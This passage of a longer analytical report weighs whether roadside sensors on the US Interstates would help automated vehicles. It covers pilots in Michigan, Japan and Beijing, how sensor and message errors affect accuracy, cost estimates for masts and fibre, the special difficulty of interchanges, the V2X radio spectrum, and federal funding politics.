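The American project closest to the proposal for the Interstates is a planned corridor between Ann Arbor and Detroit. In 2020, Michigan chose Cavnue, a company that develops roads with digital equipment, to lead it. Cavnue finished a three-mile pilot section in May 2024.

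Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company put up poles with cameras, radar and radios in the median, and paid for the design and construction itself. The equipment was meant to work with level 2 cars. Everyone except drivers of articulated lorries could use the lane. Flexible posts would separate it from the adjacent lane during tests outside peak hours.

The pilot used level 2 cars, so it could show whether the equipment improves driver assistance but not whether a car could manage without a driver. The three-mile stretch is also so short that a car at 65 mph passes through in under three minutes and may never meet a closed lane or a broken-down vehicle.

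Under the full plan, the state would equip the existing inside lane for 39 miles. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor* describes entry and exit areas at least 2,000 feet long, which would give a driver at 65 mph about 21 seconds to change lanes. This is much more time than many ramps allow, and it would make merging easier even if all the electronics failed. But a car would still have to cross the ordinary lanes to get from the ramp to the equipped lane.

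The lane would at first be open to all cars, and the state might later reserve it for connected and automated ones. This avoids asking taxpayers to pay for a lane that almost nobody can use, which was one of the objections in the 1990s. But automated cars would share the lane with human drivers for years, and in the consortium's models, mixing the two added little capacity.

Cavnue and the state agreed on commercial terms in December 2024, and the environmental review was completed on 25 April 2025, according to the federal Permitting Dashboard. The Michigan Department of Transportation had expected the pilot to end in December 2025. The agreement and the approval allow the project to go further, but neither shows how cars drove on the first three miles. Outcome data would have to include at least how many hazards the sensors found or missed and how cars responded to the warnings.

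### Japan's lane for automated lorries

Japan has worked more directly on interchanges. On some ramps, a barrier, a bend or a difference in height hides the traffic a lorry is about to join until the lorry is nearly alongside it. Engineers at NILIM, the government's research institute for land and infrastructure, designed a system in which a sensor beside the main carriageway detects approaching vehicles, a roadside computer calculates where they will be, and an antenna sends the result to the vehicle on the ramp. The institute tested an early version on the Tokyo Metropolitan Expressway in March 2020 and a later one on its test track in March 2022.

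An example with invented but plausible figures shows why a lorry would need this warning. Suppose the lorry spends 10 seconds on the ramp at 40 km/h, then takes another 15 seconds to accelerate to 80 km/h along a 250-metre slip lane. A car travelling at 100 km/h on the main road covers almost 700 metres in those 25 seconds. The car that will be beside the lorry at the end of the slip lane therefore starts about 330 metres behind it, on another road. With a warning, the lorry can adjust its speed early and aim for a gap.

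The warning has to stay up to date. If the car's driver goes 5 km/h faster for those 25 seconds, the car will be about 35 metres ahead of its forecast position, and the gap may have closed. The lorry therefore needs repeated messages or its own sensors for the last few seconds, and it would be unwise to do without the sensors.

In January 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) described a plan for a dedicated lane on the Shin-Tomei Expressway between Tokyo and Nagoya. Roadside sensors would detect fallen objects and help lorries merge, and operators would send the locations of known roadworks in advance. Officials then expected to open the lane before March, but Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that the trial began on 3 March 2025, between service areas at Numazu and Hamamatsu.

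Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which supplied the merging system, says in *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan* that its equipment can also warn lorries about obstacles too far ahead for their own sensors and recommend a speed. These warnings are the function most relevant to rare situations, though whoever sends them still has to notice the obstacle.

Several groups have used the road since. Tier IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, completed test runs in the priority lane by May 2025 with lorries based on Isuzu and Mitsubishi Fuso models, according to *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes* (Awan, 2025). In February and March 2026, a group led by the trading company Toyota Tsusho ran a single articulated lorry, automated only to level 2, on the Shin-Tomei and the older Tomei Expressway. EVMagz reports that the group was studying safety,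 performance and profitability.

By then, Aurora had been running lorries on Interstates in Texas for months with nobody driving them and no equipment along the road. Japanese expressways can be much tighter, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that a lack of roadside equipment was not the main thing holding back automated lorries on long, open motorways.

The next planned test, a merging trial on the Tokyo Metropolitan Expressway, is more demanding because the road has heavy traffic, short slip lanes, continuous curves, and ramps at a different height from the main road (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). If roadside sensors let lorries merge there more smoothly than they can with only their own sensors, that would be better evidence for instrumented roads than a long drive on the Shin-Tomei. It would be useful to measure how often lorries brake hard or abandon a merge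 with the roadside messages on and with them off. The trials so far have shown that the equipment can be installed on a working expressway, but the accounts of them don't include this comparison.

### How much roadside sensing adds to a car's own

The most relevant pilot measurement comes from Beijing, where the test zone and 15 carmakers tried two functions in real cars in 2025. One was automatic emergency braking aided by roadside data. Sun Ning, who manages the zone's operating company, told 拾元 that the cars avoided the obstacle in every test scene. The other function advised drivers what speed to keep to catch green lights, and the cars passed through the lights without stopping about 50% more often.

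The braking result is encouraging because it shows that a warning from a pole can reach a production car's brakes in time. But Sun did not say how many runs there were. Even 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 1% in those scenes. Sun also gave no success rate for the same cars without the roadside data, so the gain could be anything from zero to 100 percentage points. And the engineers chose the scenes, so the result is weak evidence about scenes they hadn't thought of.

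Yao Danya, a professor at Tsinghua University, said roadside data were not yet accurate, reliable or stable enough to control vehicles directly. The relevant Chinese standard requires a roadside system to locate vehicles to within half a metre and to detect at least 99% of objects. In practice, performance varies with the weather and the quality of the installation.

Even a system that detects each road user 99% of the time has an 18% chance of missing at least one of 20 at a junction, if the misses are independent. Tracking road users from one moment to the next would correct many of these misses, but not if the system keeps missing the same person.

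Roadside sensors help less when they fail at the same time as the car's sensors. Suppose each system misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement over the car alone. But if half of the car's misses happen in heavy rain that also blinds the roadside sensors, both fail about once in 200, and the improvement is only twofold. Unusual objects could have the same effect as rain if both systems learned from similar data. The car can't see a pedestrian behind a parked van, so almost everything the roadside sensors detect there is a gain.

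#### Delay and misalignment

Messages also become less accurate as they age. The table assumes that a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, just after the roadside sensor measures it. A receiving car can use the old position unchanged, or correct it by assuming the other car has kept its speed.

| Age of the message | Error using the old position | Error after assuming steady speed |
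|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.3 s | 3.9 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 s | 10.4 m | 3.5 m |

Correction keeps the error within the half-metre limit for almost 0.4 seconds, compared with 36 milliseconds without it. So accurate time stamps and speed data matter about as much as a fast network. The correction fails when somebody acts suddenly, which is also when the message matters most. Yao points out that mobile networks slow down when many vehicles request data at once, as they might after a crash on a busy road.

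Misalignment is harder to correct, because time stamps don't help. If the roadside system's north differs from the car's by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, and one 100 metres away about 1.7 metres. That error can make a lorry stopped on the shoulder appear to be in the traffic lane, or the reverse. The car might then brake unnecessarily or fail to stop when it should. It could also treat one cyclist as two, because its own measurement of the cyclist's position no longer matches the roadside system's.

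Liu Jianquan, who manages a connected-driving company in Shanghai, told 拾元 that automated driving and roadside help both still perform poorly in rare situations such as extreme weather and sudden events. This is only one manager's judgement, but it comes from someone who sells the technology, and it concerns the same situations that instrumented roads would solve according to the fourth premise.

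### What it would take to show fewer crashes

The trials have demonstrated accurate steering along magnets, close platoons behind barriers, and emergency braking with roadside warnings in prepared scenes. It is much harder to demonstrate that crashes fall on ordinary roads. If the three-mile pilot of Michigan's special lane carried 20,000 vehicles a day, it would see about 22 million miles of driving a year and, at Kalra and Paddock's rate for all roads, about 42 reported crashes. Chance alone could move that figure by 13 in either direction, so a 20% improvement, or about eight fewer crashes, would be undetectable in one year's data.

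The 39-mile corridor would have about 540 crashes a year. A 20% fall would be noticeable, but it would require most cars to use the equipment. If 5% of cars used it and it halved their crashes, the total would fall by about 14, well within the normal variation of 46.

Researchers could compare the connected cars with the rest. If connected cars made up 5% of the traffic, they would have about 27 crashes a year without help from the equipment and 13 or 14 if it halved the number, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The researchers would still have to allow for connected cars being newer and having different drivers. And if rare situations caused one crash in 20, connected cars would have only one or two such crashes a year, so it would take many years to detect an effect even if the equipment prevented all of them.

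Staged tests would be quicker. Engineers could close a lane without warning, hide a broken-down car behind a lorry or leave a loose load in the road, then run the same automated car through each scene many times with the roadside messages on and off. They could also delay the messages, shift the reported positions or disconnect a sensor to find the point at which the messages start to make the car drive worse.

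## What it would take to equip the US Interstates and their interchanges

A staged test needs only a few miles of road, but the argument's fifth premise is about a whole network. The US Interstate System was 48,830 miles long in 2024, or 49,116 with Puerto Rico, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). It accounts for about 1% of the country's public road length and about a quarter of the miles driven. Sixty percent of the system is rural.

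Nobody knows exactly how many interchanges the Interstate System has. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Dwight D. Eisenhower System of Interstate and Defense Highways* (1998) cites a 1978 count of 14,231 and adds that the number has probably grown somewhat. The network was 42,681 miles long in 1978, so it had about one interchange every three miles. At the same density, it would have about 16,300 today.

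### Counting the masts

Suppose there is one mast every 300 metres along the main line, covering both directions, and 12 more at each interchange for the ramps and bridges. The main line is about 78,600 kilometres long, so it needs about 262,000 masts. The 14,231 interchanges in the 1978 count need about 171,000 more, for a rough total of 433,000.

A spacing of 300 metres may be too wide. A standard roadside lidar has a range of up to 100 metres, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), so two masts 300 metres apart would leave a 100-metre gap that neither lidar could reach. Cameras or radar would have to cover that gap. Covering the main line with lidar alone would take 393,000 masts, spaced 200 metres apart.

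One short stretch of Interstate already has nearly continuous camera coverage. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.2 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville with 276 high-resolution cameras on 40 poles, installed to study traffic. The poles are 110 to 135 feet tall and about 550 feet (168 metres) apart. At that spacing, the Interstates would need about 469,000 poles, not counting extra ones for interchanges. At the same number of cameras per mile, they would need 3.2 million cameras, though a four-lane rural road could use fewer than Interstate 24, which has eight to ten lanes.

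Even these cameras lose track of vehicles. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) reports that overpasses and tall vehicles block the view and the tracking software sometimes fails, so the system may record one car as several. Traffic researchers can repair such records afterwards, but if an automated car used them live, a vehicle could vanish from its list and reappear further on as a new one.

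### What the masts would cost

Public price lists allow a rough estimate of the cost. The figures below come from different years and places, and nobody has designed the system being priced, so the total is an illustration rather than a budget.

The site is the largest cost of each mast. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *I-70 Corridor ITS Study identifies system costs for several technology applications* (2013) gives $50,000 for a camera site on Missouri's Interstates, including the mount, cabinet, power supply and network connection. Contractors in Virginia have bid about $19,000 to $25,000 for a video detection system, according to the department's *Sample Unit Cost Database*. A roadside unit (the radio) costs $3,000 to $5,000, according to the department's *Connected Vehicle System Deployment Costs* (2025). With $50,000 for the site, $22,000 for the detection system and $4,000 for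 the radio, each mast would cost $76,000, and 433,000 masts would cost about $33 billion.

The masts also need a connecting cable. The Fiber Broadband Association (2026) reported that the median cost of burying optical fibre reached $18 a foot in 2025. That is about $95,000 a mile, or $4.6 billion for the whole network.

Design and inspection would also add to the cost. They added 23% to the cost of construction in a traffic-management project on Interstate 24, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Total Cost to Deploy ITS Improvements* (2026). The same percentage here would bring the total to about $46 billion.

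Regular maintenance of a roadside unit costs 2% to 5% of its original price each year, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Survey Study from 39 State DOTs* (2024). If the same range applies to whole masts, maintenance would cost $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion a year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Remote Traffic Microwave Sensor on Corridor* lists a ten-year life for a roadside sensor. Replacing $26,000 of electronics on every mast each decade would add about $1.1 billion a year.

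| Scheme | Masts or sites | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: every 500 m, 6 per interchange | 242,000 | $28 billion | $1.0–1.5 billion |
| Middle: every 300 m, 12 per interchange | 433,000 | $46 billion | $1.8–2.8 billion |
| Dense: every 168 m, 24 per interchange | 811,000 | $82 billion | $3.3–5.2 billion |
| Interchanges only, 12 at each | 171,000 | $16 billion | $0.7–1.1 billion |
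| Closure warnings only | 17,400 | $2.3 billion | $35 million |

Camera sites, at $50,000 each, account for more than half of the $46 billion, and that price is at least 13 years old. Doubling it would raise the total to about $73 billion. The estimate also leaves out lidar, data centres and the software to run the system. On the other hand, some Interstates already have poles, power and fibre, and an order for hundreds of thousands of masts should bring the price down.

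The Interstate 24 project cost $74.5 million for 28 miles, or about $2.7 million a mile, compared with the estimate of $0.95 million a mile for the middle scheme. Much of that money bought things an automated car would not need, including 67 overhead gantries with signs for human drivers. The road is also a busy urban freeway, where most construction costs more than in open country. Equipping the whole network at $2.7 million a mile would cost $130 billion. The project's upkeep is closer to the middle scheme's, since its $1 million a year would scale up to about $1.7 billion for the network, near the bottom of that scheme's range.

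#### A scheme that only broadcasts closures

The last row of the table covers a much less ambitious system, which would send cars the locations of closed lanes and ramps but would not monitor the road. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) describes plans for such warnings, along with reduced speed limits, at ten sites on the same 28 miles of Interstate 24. Ten sites would cost $1.31 million to set up and $20,000 a year to run. Placing one site every 2.8 miles across the network would take about 17,400 sites and cost about a twentieth as much as the middle scheme.

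The cost could be lower still, because a roadside radio unit with a mobile-network link costs about $4,000 to $6,500. The radios alone would cost around $100 million nationwide, plus monthly fees. Cars that get the data feed over the mobile network don't need these radios.

Masts every 300 metres look like poor value for planned lane closures. They would be worth their cost only if they detected things nobody had reported, such as a ladder in the road, a car that broke down a minute ago, or a vehicle about to merge from behind a bridge.

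### Why interchanges are the hard part

In the middle scheme, interchanges take about 40% of the masts. Some drivers there speed up to join the highway while others slow down to leave it, often in the same lane, and curves and bridges hide some of them. One study that the Federal Highway Administration cites found signs that the crash rate rises as drivers get closer to ramps.

Interchanges are also where many traffic jams form. TRIP's *America's Interstate Highway System at 70*, published in June 2026, lists the 20 worst bottlenecks for lorries in the United States, and 18 of them are places where two highways meet.

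No standard kit would fit every interchange. *Safety Effectiveness of Highway Design Features* (1992) counts at least 12 types, including variations, and notes that most safety research has covered only the two most common, diamonds and cloverleafs. In a diamond, the ramps end at ordinary junctions with the smaller road, so a car goes from motorway driving to traffic lights and pedestrians within a few hundred metres. Interchanges of the same type also differ because their ramps bend around rivers, railways and buildings, so engineers would have to work out the sensor positions for each site. If a team could do one interchange a month, 100 teams would need about 12 years to do them all.

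A closed ramp is harder to report than a closed lane because the ramp and the main line are only a few metres apart where they split. A report that gives only the road, direction and mile marker could lead a car to treat the main line as closed, so the message has to name the ramp. The car then needs another route, and the next interchange may be several miles away. If the message arrives when the car is already in the exit lane, the car has a few seconds to rejoin the through traffic.

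#### One cloverleaf

A cloverleaf connects two motorways with eight ramps and a bridge. A driver heading north on the lower road who wants to go east takes an outer ramp before the bridge. To go west, the driver passes under the bridge, exits on the right, and follows a loop around three quarters of a circle. Drivers coming off the upper road on another loop join the northbound road just before the bridge.

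The joining and leaving drivers therefore have to swap places in a short stretch of road, and engineers call this *weaving*. A cloverleaf has four weaving stretches, one for each direction of travel, with the bridge in the middle of each. Suppose a stretch is 180 metres long, cars come off the loop at 25 mph, and the traffic beside them is doing 65 mph. A car that averages 45 mph has about nine seconds to speed up, find a gap and move over, while other cars brake and cut in front of it to reach the exit.

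Twelve masts could go in these places:

- one in the middle of each loop (four)
- one beside each outer ramp (four)
- one on the lower road on each side of the bridge (two)
- one on the upper road at each end of the bridge (two)

A single mast at the centre of a loop with a 45-metre radius would have the whole loop well within lidar range. But these four masts would add little, because a car at 25 mph can stop in about 16 metres, and its own sensors can usually see further than that around the bend.

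The weaving stretches on the lower road are much harder to cover, because raising a sensor improves its view past lorries but worsens its view under a bridge. The table assumes a lorry 4 metres tall and a bridge whose underside is 5 metres above the road, each 40 metres from the mast.

| Height of sensor | Length of road hidden behind the lorry | Length of road visible under the bridge |
|---|---|---|
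| 4.6 m (15 feet) | 267 m | The full width of the bridge |
| 10 m | 27 m | 40 m |
| 35 m (115 feet) | 5 m | 7 m |

A sensor 35 metres up, about the height of the poles on Interstate 24, has a clear view over the lorry but covers only 7 metres of road under the bridge. If the bridge is 40 metres wide, two such sensors, one on each side, would leave about 27 metres in the middle uncovered. A car at 45 mph would be out of view for more than a second and might change lanes in that time.

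A low sensor has the opposite problem. At 15 feet it can see under the bridge, but a single lorry can hide everything on the lorry's far side. *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025), an account of sensors in a highway work zone, reports that its lidar works best 10 to 15 feet above the ground. In the table, ten metres looks like a good compromise except when two lorries pass side by side.

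The obvious solution is to mount more sensors on the underside of the bridge, which brings the total to 14 or more. The bridge's owner would have to allow it, and crews would have to maintain the sensors above moving traffic. The bridge's columns would still hide some of the road.

The masts would be more useful on the upper road, because a car climbing a loop is below the level of the road it is about to join, and the barrier at the edge may hide the traffic there. A mast at the end of the bridge has a clear view of that traffic, so it could do the same job as the sensors in Japan's merging system. If an agency could afford only two masts at this cloverleaf, the two on the upper road would be the ones to buy.

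At $76,000 each, the twelve masts would cost $912,000, excluding design and inspection. The Missouri study estimated that a system to help lorries merge would cost $80,000 to $90,000 per ramp. A cloverleaf has eight places where a ramp joins a road, so that system would cost $640,000 to $720,000 per cloverleaf. This suggests that the mast estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

### Adding equipment to a road in use

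#### Power and fibre

Each pole on Interstate 24 has its own transformer, cabinet and fibre connection. That is manageable ten miles from the centre of Nashville, but 29,000 miles of Interstate are rural, and the nearest power line or fibre cable may be far from the road. The 39-state survey found that connecting a roadside unit to its local office costs about $3,000 where there is already enough capacity and up to $40,000 elsewhere. A mobile link is much cheaper, but it suits short messages better than video from several cameras, and rural coverage can be poor. Processing the video on the mast would reduce the data to a short list of objects, but would add another computer to power and maintain.

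States are gradually laying more fibre beside highways. Since March 2022, a federal "dig once" rule has required them to notify internet companies of planned road projects so that the companies can lay cable while the ground is open, but it doesn't require states to install any. In a survey for *Broadband Infrastructure* (2026), 16 of 52 states and territories told GAO, the federal government's audit office, that they had started or finished broadband projects beside federally funded highways since the rule took effect. They generally could not say whether the rule had led to those projects. An official in one state believed its agreement with the Federal Highway Administration banned broadband equipment beside Interstates, but the agency told GAO it had no such ban.

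A road agency can share the expense, as in Arizona. The state has put empty cable ducts along Interstates 17 and 19 and is adding them along part of Interstate 40 (Groff, 2025, *A big step forward for broadband internet access in Greater Arizona*). An internet company will use the ducts to reach about 30,000 homes and businesses, and the state will use the network for traffic cameras, weather stations and sensors that detect wrong-way drivers. Groff writes that the ducts also lay the groundwork for connected automated vehicles. The ducts would be useful even if those vehicles never needed them, so they are a much safer investment than the masts.

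#### More work zones

Installing the masts would create more of the situations that are difficult for self-driving cars. If each of the 433,000 masts needed a lane or shoulder closed for one night, and the work took ten years, there would be about 119 extra closures every night, or one for every 410 miles of Interstate. Crews could reduce that number by installing several masts within one long closure, but each closure would still have cones, workers and temporary signs.

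Later repairs don't always require closing a lane. The poles on Interstate 24 have a device that lowers the cameras to the ground, so a technician doesn't need a lift truck. Sensors under a bridge or in the median would be harder to reach.

#### Keeping the sensors aligned

A roadside computer needs the exact direction in which each sensor points. *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* also warns that detection software may detect and track vehicles less well when a sensor's height or angle differs from those in the training data. This would be a constant problem at interchanges, because ramps, bridges and barriers often rule out the manufacturer's recommended height or angle.

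Wind also moves the masts. Gloudemans and colleagues had theirs built so that the top moves less than 1.5 inches in a 30 mph wind. A movement of that size tilts a camera by about a tenth of a degree, which shifts the apparent position of a car 84 metres away, halfway to the next mast, by around 40 centimetres. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so at 60 mph the shift could be about 1.6 metres, nearly half the width of a lane. Ravipati's method of measuring from the lane lines in the same image would help, unless snow had covered the lines.

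Other changes are permanent. The ground settles, a lorry clips a barrier, or a technician replaces a camera and leaves it a fraction of a degree off. If one crew could check and realign one mast per working day, covering every mast once a year would take about 1,700 crews. Automatic checks could greatly reduce that number, and a national system would probably be unworkable without them.

#### Weather, damage and age

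Rain, fog and snow scatter a lidar's laser pulses, which shortens its range and produces false detections. Equipment to help cars in snow would have to rely more on radar or magnets in the road, and the mast estimate includes neither.

Traffic can also damage the equipment. Soon after Interstate 24's cameras began recording, a crash damaged the equipment on one of the 40 poles and left gaps in the data. Even if each of the 433,000 poles in a full system worked 99% of the time, more than 4,000 would be out of order at any moment, and a car on the main line would pass a broken one about every 19 miles.

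The equipment can also become obsolete while it still works. Interstate 24 had 150 roadside units, and 125 of them used DSRC, an older radio standard that newer vehicles and equipment have moved away from. Tennessee's transport department estimated that upgrading them would cost about $1.8 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Estimated annual DSRC site operations, maintenance and replacement costs* uses 2014 figures and assumes that an agency will replace each radio every five to ten years. At that rate, a road that lasts 40 years would need four to eight sets of radios.

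### Waiting for the road to be rebuilt

Many of these costs would fall if crews installed the equipment while rebuilding the road, because they would already have closed the lanes and opened the ground. The Missouri study notes that fibre ducts cost less when installed as part of a road project.

Much of the Interstate network will need rebuilding. TRIP, a research group whose sponsors include construction companies and insurers, has an interest in more road spending, but its main figures come from government bodies. It cites a U.S. Department of Transportation estimate of a $196 billion backlog in Interstate work: $58 billion for pavement, $65 billion for bridges and $73 billion for expansion and improvements. It also cites a 2019 Transportation Research Board report, which found that most of the network still has its original foundations and needs rebuilding from the bottom up. Much of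 this need isn't visible at the surface. TRIP rates 80% of Interstate pavement as good and only 3% as poor, but each new layer of asphalt on a failing base wears out sooner than the last.

The middle scheme would cost about a quarter as much as clearing the backlog. A state that spends money on masts has less for its bridges, of which 3% are in poor condition and 59% only fair. A highway engineer could reasonably argue that replacing a worn-out bridge helps every driver from the day it opens, while a mast helps only cars that can receive and use its messages.

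The total is still small compared with spending on the Interstates. The Transportation Research Board recommended raising that spending from $23 billion in 2018 to $57 billion a year for 20 years, and the middle scheme would cost less than one year at the higher rate. Missouri has begun a $2.8 billion project to rebuild and widen roughly 200 miles of Interstate 70 between St. Louis and Kansas City, which it expects to finish in 2030. Adding masts at $0.95 million a mile would raise the cost by about $190 million, or 7%. Construction cost alone is therefore not a strong reason to call the fifth premise false.

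Timing is a bigger difficulty. If states rebuilt the whole network evenly over 20 years, they would finish about 2,400 miles a year. Sensors installed in the first year would reach the end of their ten-year life when only half the network was equipped. Until the work was finished, cars would pass in and out of equipped stretches, so they would need to be able to drive without the sensors.

States could avoid part of this problem by installing only the long-lasting parts during reconstruction. Ducts, power connections and mast foundations could last for decades, and states could add the electronics once cars had a proven use for them. If the sensors turned out to be unnecessary, the ducts could still carry broadband cables.

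They could also start with the busiest roads. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Study on the Development of Indiana's Connected and Automated Vehicle Roadmap*, recommend that Indiana prioritize key freight routes and urban corridors. TRIP counts 9,427 miles of urban Interstate as congested, about a fifth of the Interstate network. Equipping those miles would cost about $9 billion at the middle scheme's average cost per mile, though the actual cost would be higher because interchanges are closer together in cities. This plan would also leave out the long rural stretches where snow, fog and a lack of nearby help make it hardest for a car to cope by itself.

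### The other 99% of roads

A level 5 car also has to drive on the 4.16 million miles of public road that are not Interstates. Local roads alone make up 69% of the country's road length. An average mile of non-Interstate road carries about 1,600 vehicles a day, compared with about 48,000 on an average mile of Interstate, so each mast there would serve about a thirtieth as many vehicles.

The middle scheme would cost about half a cent per mile driven on the Interstates, counting its yearly costs and its construction cost spread over 20 years. The same equipment on an average mile of other road would cost about 16 cents per mile driven. Putting a mast every 300 metres along all of these other roads would take 22 million masts and cost about $1.7 trillion, not counting fibre or extra sensors at junctions.

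A less extreme extension would cover the National Highway System, which includes the Interstates and other major routes. It is about 222,000 miles long and carries 55% of traffic. Equipping all of it would mean four and a half times as much road as the Interstates for about twice as much traffic. Beyond that system, the traffic covered per mile equipped falls quickly. Most of the remaining roads belong to states, counties and towns, and about 3 million miles are outside the main federal highway funding programme.

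The Interstates are also the safest roads even without instruments. According to TRIP, they had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, compared with 1.39 on other roads, and accounted for about 12% of all road deaths. Even if instrumented Interstates had no fatal crashes, about 88% of the deaths would remain. Most of the situations that Waymo's cars handled badly on city streets would also remain, including the school buses in Austin and the dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

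## Who would pay, who would be liable and what could fail

A mast beside an Interstate can help only vehicles that can receive its messages. If 20% of driving takes place on equipped roads and 20% of vehicles have receivers, the equipment can help in 20% × 20%, or 4%, of driving. The table's figures are based on the assumption that vehicles with receivers use the same mix of roads as other vehicles.

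| Share of driving on equipped roads | 5% of vehicles have receivers | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

Road agencies and carmakers each gain more if the other goes first. Suppose an agency raises the share of driving on equipped roads from 20% to 50%. Coverage, the share of all driving done by vehicles with receivers on equipped roads, rises by 6 percentage points if a fifth of vehicles have receivers, but by 30 points if all of them do. A carmaker that adds receivers today sells a feature that works on very few roads. Both therefore have a reason to wait, which economists call a coordination problem. Change would be slow even after carmakers committed. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and own about 290 million, so if every new vehicle had a receiver, it would take about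 nine years for half of all vehicles to have one.

Fleets can avoid the problem. A company that runs lorries between two depots on an equipped road can put a receiver in every lorry and get 100% coverage, whatever the national figure. A single corridor open to everyone, like the one planned in Michigan, solves only half the problem, because the road has the equipment but the cars using it are no more likely than others to have receivers. Work-zone feeds mostly avoid the problem, since many new cars already have a mobile connection.

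### A radio mandate and a shrinking band

A government can end the waiting by requiring one side to act first. In December 2016, NHTSA proposed to require short-range radios in all new cars and light trucks. Each vehicle would have broadcast its position and speed about ten times a second, using the older DSRC standard. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), a national plan for V2X, NHTSA estimated that two uses of the radios could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year. One warns drivers about cross traffic at junctions, and the other warns them about oncoming traffic when they turn left.

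Those figures assume full adoption. Both vehicles need a radio, so if 20% of vehicles had one, the warnings would work for only 4% of pairs and prevent roughly 18,000 to 25,000 crashes. Junction crashes also happen mostly on ordinary streets, so the estimate has little bearing on the Interstates.

NHTSA never made the rule final and formally withdrew it in November 2023. By then, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, was phasing out DSRC, the radio standard in the proposal. The FCC had reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum around 5.9 gigahertz for transport in 1999, but two decades later very few cars used it. According to *The Future of V2X* (2021), by the road technology trade association ITS America, the FCC voted in November 2020 to open 45 of the 75 megahertz to unlicensed devices, such as Wi-Fi routers. The remaining 30 would go to C-V2X, a newer standard that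 is based on mobile phone technology and can't exchange messages with DSRC. Existing DSRC radios had to move into the upper 30 megahertz by July 2022, according to *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021).

A narrower band carries fewer messages at once. According to a filing published by NTIA, which manages the federal government's use of spectrum, the cut would severely limit the amount and type of messages and hold back cooperative automated driving. This would matter more for roadside sensing than for simple alerts, because a list of every vehicle near an interchange is much longer than one car's position. NHTSA (2024) told Congress that C-V2X radios handled congestion and interference about as well as DSRC in early tests, but the agency wanted more tests with real applications. No spectrum had been set aside for C-V2X's 5G successor.

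Until the FCC finished its rules, agencies needed waivers to use the new radios, and the FCC had granted 50 by April 2024. It adopted final rules that November and gave operators about two years to retire DSRC. States that had moved early, such as Tennessee on Interstate 24, were left with radios to replace, which gives other states a good reason to move slowly next time.

### The 2024 plan and what became of it

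The U.S. Department of Transportation set these targets in August 2024:

| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | All |
| Junctions with signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Vehicles | 2 carmakers committed | 5 models capable | 6 carmakers producing them, 20 models capable |

The 2028 target covers about 44,000 miles, almost the length of the Interstate System. Meeting it would cost about $2.1 billion at the price of Interstate 24's closure-warning sites, one every 2.8 miles. The plan included no mandate or dedicated money, and the department counted only about $200 million in active grant-funded projects.

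The plan would also equip roads well ahead of cars. If the five models due by 2031 each sell 200,000 a year for three years, that would be 3 million vehicles, or about 1% of those on the road. Half of the National Highway System carries something like 27% of traffic, so V2X would be available in about 0.3% of driving. The targets concern messages rather than roadside sensing, so a state could meet them with transmitters that broadcast closures, without installing anything that could detect a fallen ladder.

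Since then, the funding has not arrived. In August 2025, ITS America (2025) asked for a dedicated $5 billion for road technology, arguing that existing grants suit demonstrations but are too small and narrow to equip a network. It calculates that programmes specifically for deploying technology received 0.10% of the surface transportation money in the 2021 infrastructure law.

The next law was due in 2026. On 22 May, a House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year bill. *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act*, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary, lists several provisions that would help. States could spend existing safety and congestion funds on "digital infrastructure", and SMART, a grant programme that has paid for V2X projects, would continue until 2031. But SMART would give priority to technologies that are not yet widely deployed, which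 favours new pilots over the expansion of proven systems. The summary lists no innovation programme reserved for V2X. ITS America (2026) welcomed the bill and asked for "greater directed investment".

In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to let SMART expire (Fischer, Peters and colleagues, 2026, *DOT Secretary Duffy Reiterates Surface Transportation Reauthorization Priorities*). He also asked for a ban on mandates that would require vehicles to have automated driving technology. The ban might not cover V2X radios, which are not automated driving technology, but a new radio mandate looks unlikely under this administration.

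Congress has so far only extended the existing programmes until 11 December, with the House giving final approval on 1 September, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The extension left out the advance funding that the 2021 law had guaranteed. The deadline moved, "but not all of the money moved with it", according to an attorney in Obando's *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (2026).

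The full House never voted on the new bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee from January, wants to base the next bill on it, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Davis works for an advocacy group that would rather Congress started again. The first two years of the plan's four-year opening stage have passed without the law or the money that would make its first target plausible.

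### Fifty owners

States own and run most Interstates. The federal government usually pays up to 90% of the cost of an Interstate construction project, but states are responsible for most of the upkeep. A state could therefore build masts largely with federal money and then struggle to maintain them. Running the middle scheme, with a mast every 300 metres, would cost an average state $36 million to $56 million a year.

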